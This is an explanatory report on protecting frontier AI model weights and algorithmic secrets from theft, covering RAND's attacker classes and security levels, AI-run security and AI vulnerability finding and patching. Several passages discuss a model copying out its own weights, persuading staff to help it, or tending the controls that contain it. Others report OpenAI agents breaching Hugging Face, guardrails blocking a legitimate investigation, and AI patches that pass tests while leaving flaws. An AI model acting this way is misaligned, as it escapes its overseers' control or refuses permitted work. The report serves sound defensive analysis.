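# Can AI Systems Secure Their Own Weights and Code Against Theft and Intrusion?

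## What is being protected, from whom, and what it means for an AI to secure itself

Once trained, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model's outputs are good, and the weights then determine how the model turns any input into an answer. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep the weights private. Their customers send questions over the internet and get answers back without getting access to the file. Anyone who obtained a copy could run the model on their own hardware and alter it as they liked.

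Protecting an AI system's weights and the code around them from theft is an unusually hard computer security problem, because the thief may be the intelligence service of a large state. One hope is that AI systems will do much of this work, including protecting their own weights.

### What a thief would gain

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but might be able to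 work that out from the weights.

The safeguards are also easy to remove. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team and later founded a research group that studies what attackers can do with AI, described how in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. His group took Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, and trained it a little more on example answers to questions it would normally refuse. For under a couple of hundred dollars, this removed most of the refusals and left the model's other abilities in place. Meta had given the weights of Llama 2's predecessor to researchers on request, and within a couple of weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download.

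Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the know-how to train the next model, though. Ladish thought that someone with GPT-4's weights could have launched a competitor at once, but would still have needed source code and good engineers to train a successor. That know-how is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, or "algorithmic secrets" for short. A secret might be a better way of cleaning training data, or a way to run a finished model on fewer chips. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen secret does not give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.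 It is worth much less to a thief who lacks the chips, data and staff to use it.

Neither asset sits in one place. RAND listed five environments where a company has to protect its models:

- the clusters that train them
- the research systems where staff modify and study trained models
- the servers that run models for the company's own use
- the inference servers that answer customers
- the machines of outside organisations that run a model on their own premises

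Staff laptops should not hold weights, and RAND's second-lowest security level already forbids it. But laptops do hold code and logins to the servers. Algorithmic secrets are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads, so they leak far more easily than weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. They call these attack vectors and sort them into nine categories:

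- running unauthorised code
- stealing or abusing logins
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten and less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software
- reaching protected networks by unusual means, including wiretaps and leaked electromagnetic signals
- physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover
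- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning bribes, extortion and planted employees

RAND then defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and had the experts estimate how likely each class was to succeed with each attack vector. The last column below gives the estimates for one vector, finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that trains and runs models.

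| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Budget | Level meant to stop it | Chance of success with this vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Under 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | 20–40% |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 | 60–80% |
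| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 | 60–80% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% |

These percentages assume the target is an average technology company with only basic, widely available protections, so they are not the odds against a leading AI developer. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps may remain. The percentages are also rounded figures based on expert opinion, and RAND marked this attack vector as one whose nature could change very rapidly.

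For other vectors, the estimated chance of success changes differently with the attacker's capability. Social engineering, which means tricking an employee, already works for amateurs about half the time. Planting a job candidate is very unlikely to work for anyone below the level of a state, but very likely to work for the top class. Each estimate covers a single operation, and states can try again. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4-style operations a year, though not all against the same victim.

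The security levels mirror the attacker classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers, and so on. Each level includes everything below it and demands more redundancy, with two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. For SL5, RAND required only a plausible claim to stop most OC5 operations, and it judged the level impossible to achieve in 2024. People broadly share the goal of SL5, but the experts disagreed a great deal about the measures needed. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

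The framework has since become more concrete. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (RAND, 2026) sets out 262 controls, which RAND's researchers think a company could put in place within six to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the top level, intended to make that level reachable by 2028 or 2029. Today's leading companies are far from it. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

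### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

An outside thief has to get in, reach the weights and get them out. Thieves usually get in by exploiting a flaw, and the most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the people who could fix them don't yet know about. Ladish guessed in 2024 that one for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars. Using it is also risky, because if the victim notices, Google fixes the flaw and the money is lost.

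The number of flaws an attacker could find depends on the attack surface, which is every place where the attacker could try to get in. At an AI company, according to Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, this includes every developer's laptop, the cloud servers, the systems for collecting data and training models, the customer interface, and the people who run it all. The Linux kernel alone, the core of the operating system on most servers, has more than 20 million lines of code. The security researcher Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes, said that for persistent attackers "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug there is "just a detail."

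Breaking in and getting the weights out are separate problems. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 study, considers an attacker who has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access and so cannot copy them to a USB drive. The attacker must send an enormous file over the network without anyone noticing.

An insider starts with some of this already done. The term covers employees who steal or leak on their own initiative and those who have been bribed, blackmailed or planted. It also covers an outsider using an employee's account, because the outsider's activity is hard to distinguish from the employee's. RAND estimated that a criminal syndicate has a 60–80% chance of succeeding through bribery, the same as its estimate for a standard state operation. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders.

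The model itself could also be the thief, by copying its own weights out without permission. This is called self-exfiltration, and none of RAND's 38 vectors describes it. Thiergart and colleagues classify it as "a distinct form of insider threat" and expect defences against states to cover much of it, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at a model that misbehaves.

Ladish also saw a lot of overlap. Rules that stop any one person from releasing the weights hinder both a spy and a model that has talked one employee into helping it. Monitoring the logs for odd behaviour should catch both. Ladish worried more about persuasion. A company can disconnect a model that is a brilliant hacker from the network, but researchers who study a model have to read what it writes. Filan objected that companies already have to worry about human spies on the staff. Ladish answered that a spy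 can rarely talk several colleagues into joining in, whereas a sufficiently persuasive AI might. Ladish was speculating and did not claim to know when such an ability would appear. If it did, requiring two or three people to approve a transfer would protect less than it seems to.

### Barriers that do not depend on trust

Some defences are meant to work even after an attacker is inside the network. One is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the network in a given time. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to get out. The limit would not stop the theft of an algorithmic secret that fits in a short note.

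Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even while a program uses it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read the weights.

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program does what a written specification requires. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers every case the specification describes. It does not protect against mistakes in the specification or attacks that the specification's writers did not anticipate.

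### What it means for an AI to secure itself

"Self-securing" here means that an AI system designs, builds or runs the security of the computers that hold its own weights and code. The term covers very different arrangements, depending on how much people still decide. For example, if someone logs in to a weight server at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop, a person might decide how to respond, or the AI might.

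- **AI-assisted security:** AI is a tool of the human security staff. A model reads the logs and flags the login, and a member of the team decides whether to lock the account.
- **AI-built security:** AI designs and builds defences that humans approve. A model came up with the rule that locks such accounts and wrote the code for it, and engineers checked and approved both before switching them on.
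- **AI-run security:** AI operates the defences with little human review. A model locks the account, tightens the rule and perhaps changes who may log in at all, and people read about it later, if they read about it.

These degrees apply to tasks more than to companies. A developer might let AI block suspicious logins unsupervised and still insist that an engineer read every change to the code that handles the weights. OpenAI says its protections include AI tools, ProtoThema reported, so its security is at least AI-assisted, but it is unclear from this statement whether it goes further. The line between AI-built and AI-run security can also blur without anyone deciding it should, as when a model writes more code than engineers can properly read and their approval becomes a formality.

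The defending AI, the system that does the security work, doesn't have to be the model it protects. It could be another copy of that model, an older and weaker model whose behavior the staff know well, or another company's product. If it is the same model, it maintains the security controls that are supposed to contain it, which matters a great deal if self-exfiltration is a concern.

A separate AI defender's safety guardrails can stop it from helping. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help with the investigation, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But the guardrails on leading closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because analysing the attackers'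 methods looked like an attempted attack. The staff turned to open-weight models, which they could run on their own machines.

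## Why keeping the weights contained may depend on AI-built security

The leading companies are still well short of SL5, and the case for giving AI much of the remaining work is mostly a case about time:

1. If people do all the work, building security that can stop a leading state's top-priority operation takes years.
2. AI companies will have models worth such an operation sooner than that.
3. Attackers will have AI help as well, so defences that would be good enough today won't stay good enough.
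4. So either AI builds defences fast enough to close the gap, or a state gets the weights.

The conclusion holds only if nothing else can close the gap. Several people have proposed measures that might, including starting earlier, getting government help, and keeping the most dangerous models in sealed buildings.

### The five-year estimate

The usual figure for how long people would need to secure model weights against the most capable attackers is five years. It comes from a 2024 RAND report, in which the researchers wrote that developing and deploying the necessary measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". They gave five years as an example rather than a forecast. Ladish repeated the figure in a 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, then told the audience that he didn't know enough to judge whether it was true and would love someone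 to prove it wrong.

Other estimates are vaguer but also put the work at years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that companies need state-grade security before the models that require it exist. He expected this to take many years because it needs new hardware, very different data centres and repeated testing and correction. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, wrote a year later in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US would still be years away from being able to protect these systems even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. Thiergart and colleagues' target of 2028 or 2029 is also four or five years after RAND's report.

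These estimates are closer to one estimate than to five independent ones. Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's researchers, Aschenbrenner recommended a RAND report as the best public resource, and Thiergart and colleagues took the idea of SL5 from that report.

The newest evidence suggests that containment may not depend on AI-built security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models, which RAND thinks companies or governments could build now with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. But it also limits the building's connections to the outside, keeps its software fixed and allows few people to enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects,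 and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

So five years now looks too long for a model that only has to run in a sealed building, but is harder to dismiss for one that a company also trains, studies and sells online. Nevo said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers can't extract its weights.

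### When a model becomes worth a state's full effort

Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build better models. He thought that stealing GPT-4, by contrast, would not have done much for China. Thiergart and colleagues likewise intend SL5 mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

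The gap between those dates and the 2028 or 2029 target for SL5 is between zero and about two years. Companies that raise money on the promise of such systems have a reason to forecast early dates for them, but a company that believes its forecast should plan its security around it.

A state also has to realize that the model is worth the effort of stealing. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had not yet grasped how much advanced AI would matter, so American companies only needed to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making. That advantage was bound to be temporary. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how much effort a state is making because, as Ladish pointed out, most state hacking goes undetected. He suspected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies.

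Attackers will almost certainly have AI help. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave a few partners early access so they could fix them. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026) notes that it is much less clear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Nevo worried that attackers can use a new tool against existing flaws immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approvals and coordinate before they deploy anything. Ladish thought AI might give defenders an "asymmetric advantage". Both could be right if a company has a powerful model months before its attackers do but takes those months to approve its use.

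### How much time AI could save

Suppose the whole job would take people H months. AI cannot speed up a share p of it, and makes the rest s times faster. If the two parts happen one after the other, the job takes

T = H × (p + (1 − p)/s)

Programmers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split between processors.

Suppose H = 60 months, which is RAND's five years, with p = 0.3 and s = 10. The values of p and s are made up because nobody has measured them for this job. The slow part takes 18 months and the rest shrinks from 42 months to 4.2, for a total of about 22 months. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get the total below 18 months. The table gives the total in months for other made-up values.

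| Share AI can't speed up (p) | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 30 |

Once AI is fairly good at the work, lowering p saves much more time than raising s. Starting from the 22-month case, doubling the AI's speed, s, would save about two months, while cutting p from 0.3 to 0.2 would save more than five.

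Construction clearly belongs in p. Thiergart and colleagues want walls and server racks that block electromagnetic leaks, and entrances that let people through one at a time, and they warn that companies can't add these at short notice. Security features in AI chips also belong in p, because they take years to develop and a company has to press the chipmaker for them while the chip's basic design is still open.

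A standard US government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers, because investigators go through criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, so many of the people a secure project wanted might never pass. AI could read the records faster, but it can't make people available for interviews or give a private company a government's legal power to investigate them.

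The share p can change, however. Nevo expects SL5 rules to apply only to small groups who work directly on the most advanced models, since most staff don't need to read the weights. Fewer people with access means less vetting. AI can't do much to speed up vetting, but it might reduce how much is needed by designing systems that require fewer trusted people.

The formula also assumes that no work starts before the AI is available. If a company finished the 18 months of slow work in advance, AI that sped up the remaining 42 months of work sevenfold would finish it in six months. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want AI companies to begin the slow work now, so that they could switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. In 2024, RAND also advised companies that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slow measures for the higher levels while still working on the lower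 ones.

AI could cut the time needed to secure the weights from several years to a few months, but a company can't rely on that if it has put off the slow work.

### Whether governments have to supply it

Some of the slow work may be more than any company can do alone. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. RAND thought SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could be enough.

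Ladish argued that companies also lack the incentive to reach SL5. He guessed that it might cost around a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Nevo added that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a company's systems for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

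Testing is another reason to involve governments. A company needs attackers as good as a state's to find out whether its defences would stop a state, and Ladish thought the best attackers work for governments. Government attackers can also do things that would be illegal for a hired tester, such as planting a spy on the staff. Nevo proposed quarterly attack exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies, and government-owned SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

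Governments have a poor record of protecting their own secrets, though. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government's files on people with security clearances. Ladish also thought the best defenders work at technology companies, and he feared what a government might do with sole control of advanced AI. He wanted a partnership but admitted he had no clear plan for one.

Government help wouldn't remove the need for AI either. Governments could provide guards, legal powers and skilled attackers for testing, but someone would still have to secure the enormous amount of software that AI companies use. Nevo put the largest companies' code at up to billions of lines.

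### The bootstrapping problem

A company that wants its best model to secure the computers holding that model's weights has to keep the weights safe until that work is done. On the day training ends, only the old defences protect them. If someone steals the weights then, the thief will still have a copy after engineers fix the flaw that allowed the theft and the model builds better defences.

Aschenbrenner thinks the worst time for a theft is just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion immediately, even if it had been far behind. The US would lose its lead and the time that lead gave it to make the technology safe.

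Suppose the first AI that can do security work ten times faster is also the first model worth a state's full effort to steal. Under the made-up numbers, its weights are inadequately defended for about 22 months if nobody has started the slow work, or about four months if that work is finished. That four-month exposure falls to zero if an earlier model, one that no state would spend a billion dollars to steal, can do the same work at least four months sooner.

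It is unclear whether companies will get those four months. Mythos is a discouraging example because its ability to find flaws made it useful to defenders and dangerous in attackers' hands at the same time. It was presumably worth stealing for that ability alone. But a state would probably want a fully automated AI researcher even more than an AI that is good at hacking, so a company could use a model like Mythos to prepare before the researcher arrives. This only works if the company spends the time between the two on its defences.

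A company could also avoid relying on AI-built security by keeping the model in a sealed building, which people can build with existing technology before the model is finished. Nevo suggested in 2025 that small, highly secure pilot sites could also serve as emergency housing for models that prove, after training, too dangerous to risk being stolen. A model inside could still read code and propose fixes, as fast as the building's connections allow, but the company would give up most of the model's commercial value while it was kept there.

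### Whether "state-proof" security exists

All of this assumes that some level of security would be enough. In one online exchange, a commenter wanted "state-proof" protection for weights by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold. Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no protection is state-proof. The first then proposed, as a test, that an attempt to steal the weights should have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years if it were among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year.

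The sceptic still thought this was out of reach for a file that a company has to keep using, even with every measure on RAND's list. The sceptic also doubted that companies would adopt those measures, because clients who are told that only one measure will give them the assurance they want tend to refuse it, install something much weaker and call it equivalent. Effective security would nearly shut an AI company down, so the sceptic preferred to plan for what happens after a theft.

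The proposed test is more useful than the term "state-proof" alone because it specifies an attacker, a probability and a period. But it is less demanding than the term suggests. If the risk stayed constant, a system that passed would have roughly a 23–43% chance of losing its weights within five years. The commenter who proposed the test also thought that attackers might soon afterwards make efforts beyond anything SL5 is meant to stop.

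The best answer to this pessimism is *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He concedes that attackers have many ways in and only need to succeed once. He also concedes that a measure that halved a company's speed would be commercially impossible, and that requiring security clearances would shut out many foreign researchers whom American companies can't do without. He therefore aims only to protect the weights of the few models that most need it.

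Model weights are large, at least a few terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, so a limit on outgoing data can hold them back. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, because customers and most researchers can use an interface that returns answers without revealing the file. Brundage also proposes guards, checks on every cable, and a rule that several people must approve any transfer. The aim is to make stealing the weights cost far more than training a similar model. Companies and governments could share the cost of developing the security tools.

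Brundage's favourite precedent is cryptography. A few organisations hold secret keys that let browsers check whether a website is genuine. These keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. Nevo's remarks to AI Frontiers suggest that the comparison is weakest on whether using a secret reveals it. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI models. Researchers have already extracted part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

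Brundage thinks better design can solve that problem, and says he hasn't seen an argument that protecting weights is impossible. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can protect them, but it doesn't show that anyone will do so in time. Brundage himself wrote that secure AI was not keeping pace with AI progress.

His plan doesn't rely on AI-built defences. If it works, keeping the weights contained depends mainly on chips, cables, buildings and rules, and AI is helpful but not necessary. But most of those things take a long time to build, so the plan needs an early start.

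Brundage considers most algorithmic secrets too costly to protect. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He thought only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and pointed out that trading firms protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such secrets and note that a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough. AI-built defences can make code harder to steal, but they would do little to stop a researcher from revealing secrets in conversation.

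### When a delay is enough

Better security might not stop a state from stealing the weights, but it could slow the theft down. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written about how to handle advanced AI, made this point to Rob Wiblin in an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). The state could be forced to spend more money, take more risks and wait more months. By the time it succeeded, the company might have a better model.

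Wiblin objected that the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which China could easily pay. He suggested that perhaps companies should not train such models at all, or should train them inside the US National Security Agency. Karnofsky answered that refusing to train is not much of a plan unless the whole world agrees to it forever, and that if the agency can keep a model safe, a company could probably learn to do the same. He also doubted that having enough money would guarantee a successful theft, because people often botch difficult operations, and a few failed attempts might take up the whole period that matters.

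How much a delay is worth depends on what the thief would do with the model. A stolen chatbot loses value as newer models come out, but a stolen model that can do AI research can help its new owner build newer models. A six-month delay therefore matters most if the company has used the time to get further ahead or to make its next model harder to steal.

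## Using AI to find and fix flaws in the systems that hold the weights

Of all the security work an AI company has to do, finding flaws in software is where AI has the strongest record. A company that wants to use AI this way on the systems around its weights has to go through seven steps:

1. List every system that touches the weights.
2. Search each one for flaws.
3. Confirm that each suspected flaw is real.
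4. Rank the real flaws by how dangerous they are.
5. Write a fix.
6. Test the fix.
7. Deploy it on every machine that runs the flawed software.

Finding flaws used to be the slowest step in securing a system. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI now finds serious flaws faster than people can verify, report and fix them.

### Listing the systems and searching them

The list has to cover everything that could give an attacker a route to the weights, including the operating system, the software that keeps different users' jobs apart, the firmware on the chips, and the inference software that loads the weights and answers customers. Researchers disclosed 212 flaws in inference and serving software in the first eight months of 2026, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nearly a quarter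 were in servers that didn't check who was making a request or could be tricked into making requests for an attacker. Flaws like these can let the attacker extract a saved model. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of AI-related flaws and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure.

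AI can help draw up the list. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw-finding system from Mandiant, Google's security consulting arm, that starts with an agent mapping the code and marking the parts to skip. A person reviews the map before the next step, which is worthwhile because nobody will search a system that is missing from it. Other agents then find every place where outside input enters the program, collect the code that is supposed to check that input, and suggest ways the checks might fail. Several more agents debate each suggestion. During an investigation into stolen company code, the system found more than 100 serious flaws in two days, and people then confirmed all of them.

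Fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to other software until something breaks, have found flaws in bulk for years, but they miss any flaw that doesn't cause a crash. Language models can reason about what the code was supposed to do. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams used language models to build systems that searched millions of lines of code for flaws to patch. Individual models were still weak at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws at a rate of 5% on one test, up from 2% for the model before it, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. OpenAI's systems had also found zero-days in other people's software by June 2025, when the company published *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

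Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had missed. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, gave more than 40 companies $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

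CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three tiers. The least restricted tier is only for a small group of organisations that Anthropic vets with the US government.

Other companies' results suggest that the jump isn't limited to Anthropic. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face began when an agent found a zero-day in one of the few programs connecting its test environment to the internet. NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, found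 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), 92% were of kinds that fuzzers don't usually catch, such as missing permission checks. But Palo Alto Networks hasn't named any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count.

### Confirming and ranking the flaws

Confirming suspected flaws is now one of the slow steps. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and pays six outside security firms to check what its models find. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real.

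With a rate that high, a company could consider fixing everything the AI reports without reviewing it first. That would waste effort on roughly one finding in 17, and each unnecessary change to working code might break something. The 94% also includes duplicates and real bugs that aren't worth fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its totals fell between October and November partly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

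AI can also confirm that some suspected flaws are real. CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and fixes flaws, became available to customers as a managed service in July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, describes how the agent builds an attack for each suspected flaw and runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attack can do no harm. If the attack works, that confirms the flaw. A missing permission check is harder to confirm this way, because someone first has to know who should have had permission.

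Models are less reliable at ranking flaws by severity. Outside reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with the rating for only 62%. A company could instead start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. This would save a lot of work, because Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That approach makes sense for a business worried about ordinary crime, but a state that wants the weights would prefer a flaw that nobody has seen anyone use.

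Ranking flaws one at a time can also underrate the danger of flaws used together. An unreleased Anthropic model combined four flaws in Chrome to get past several layers of protection, as Root.cz reported in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. For a company guarding weights, whether a flaw could help an attacker reach them matters more than how severe it looks by itself.

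### Writing and testing the fix

Companies already use AI to fix flaws on a large scale. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and repairing code, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI announced a similar effort, Project Daybreak, in June 2026.

A count of patches doesn't show whether they work, though. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six complicated, high-impact flaws. The researchers varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information and the way the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration. They counted a patch as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met this standard. Some fixed only part of the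 flaw, and others added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix the intended flaw. Six deliberately hard cases are weak evidence for such a general claim, and both companies have released newer models since. But hard cases matter a lot here, because a state has the patience to look for flaws that a patch only partly fixed.

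The study also suggests how to test a patch. Passing the existing tests isn't enough, because they missed the original flaw. A company can rerun the original attack, have a second model look for other routes to the same mistake, and check that ordinary inputs still produce the same results. With AI, these checks take little effort, but someone who knows the code still has to decide whether a change in behaviour is harmless.

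In open-source software, people have become the main constraint. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the early results suspicious. He complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures that May, so readers can see what has changed since.

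| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic probably doesn't know about some fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them. Even so, AI companies run a lot of open-source software, and somebody else's model might also find any flaw in the backlog.

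### Deploying the fix in time

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into a working attack used to take skilled people weeks. When Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 security patches for Firefox, the model produced eight working attacks in about 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. The first was ready 18 days before Mozilla shipped the version containing the fix.

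Organisations take far longer than that to install patches, with an industry average of 55 days according to Palo Alto Networks. Project Zero now assumes, as an imperfect but reasonable model, that attackers can use a flaw as soon as a patch for it appears. It will therefore publish each flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, even if no fix exists, and will shorten that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic is moving to 30 days for serious flaws. Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up."

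An AI company is better placed than most to install fixes quickly because it controls many of the machines involved. Mozilla has to get an update onto millions of people's computers, while an AI company can update its own servers the same day if it is willing to interrupt a training run or temporarily take machines away from customers. If the flaw is in outside software, the company still has to wait for someone else's fix or write its own. That is one reason Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which Mathur mentions in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

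### Anthropic's 18,000 issues

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what AI was finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes the passage and says its author had seen other companies report far higher numbers.

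Anthropic's 18,000 fixes to its own systems are good evidence that a company can fix the flaws it finds when it controls the code. By comparison, open-source maintainers are known to have fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The 18,000 fixes also mean that Anthropic's systems had at least that many issues, some of them presumably when the company already had weights worth stealing.

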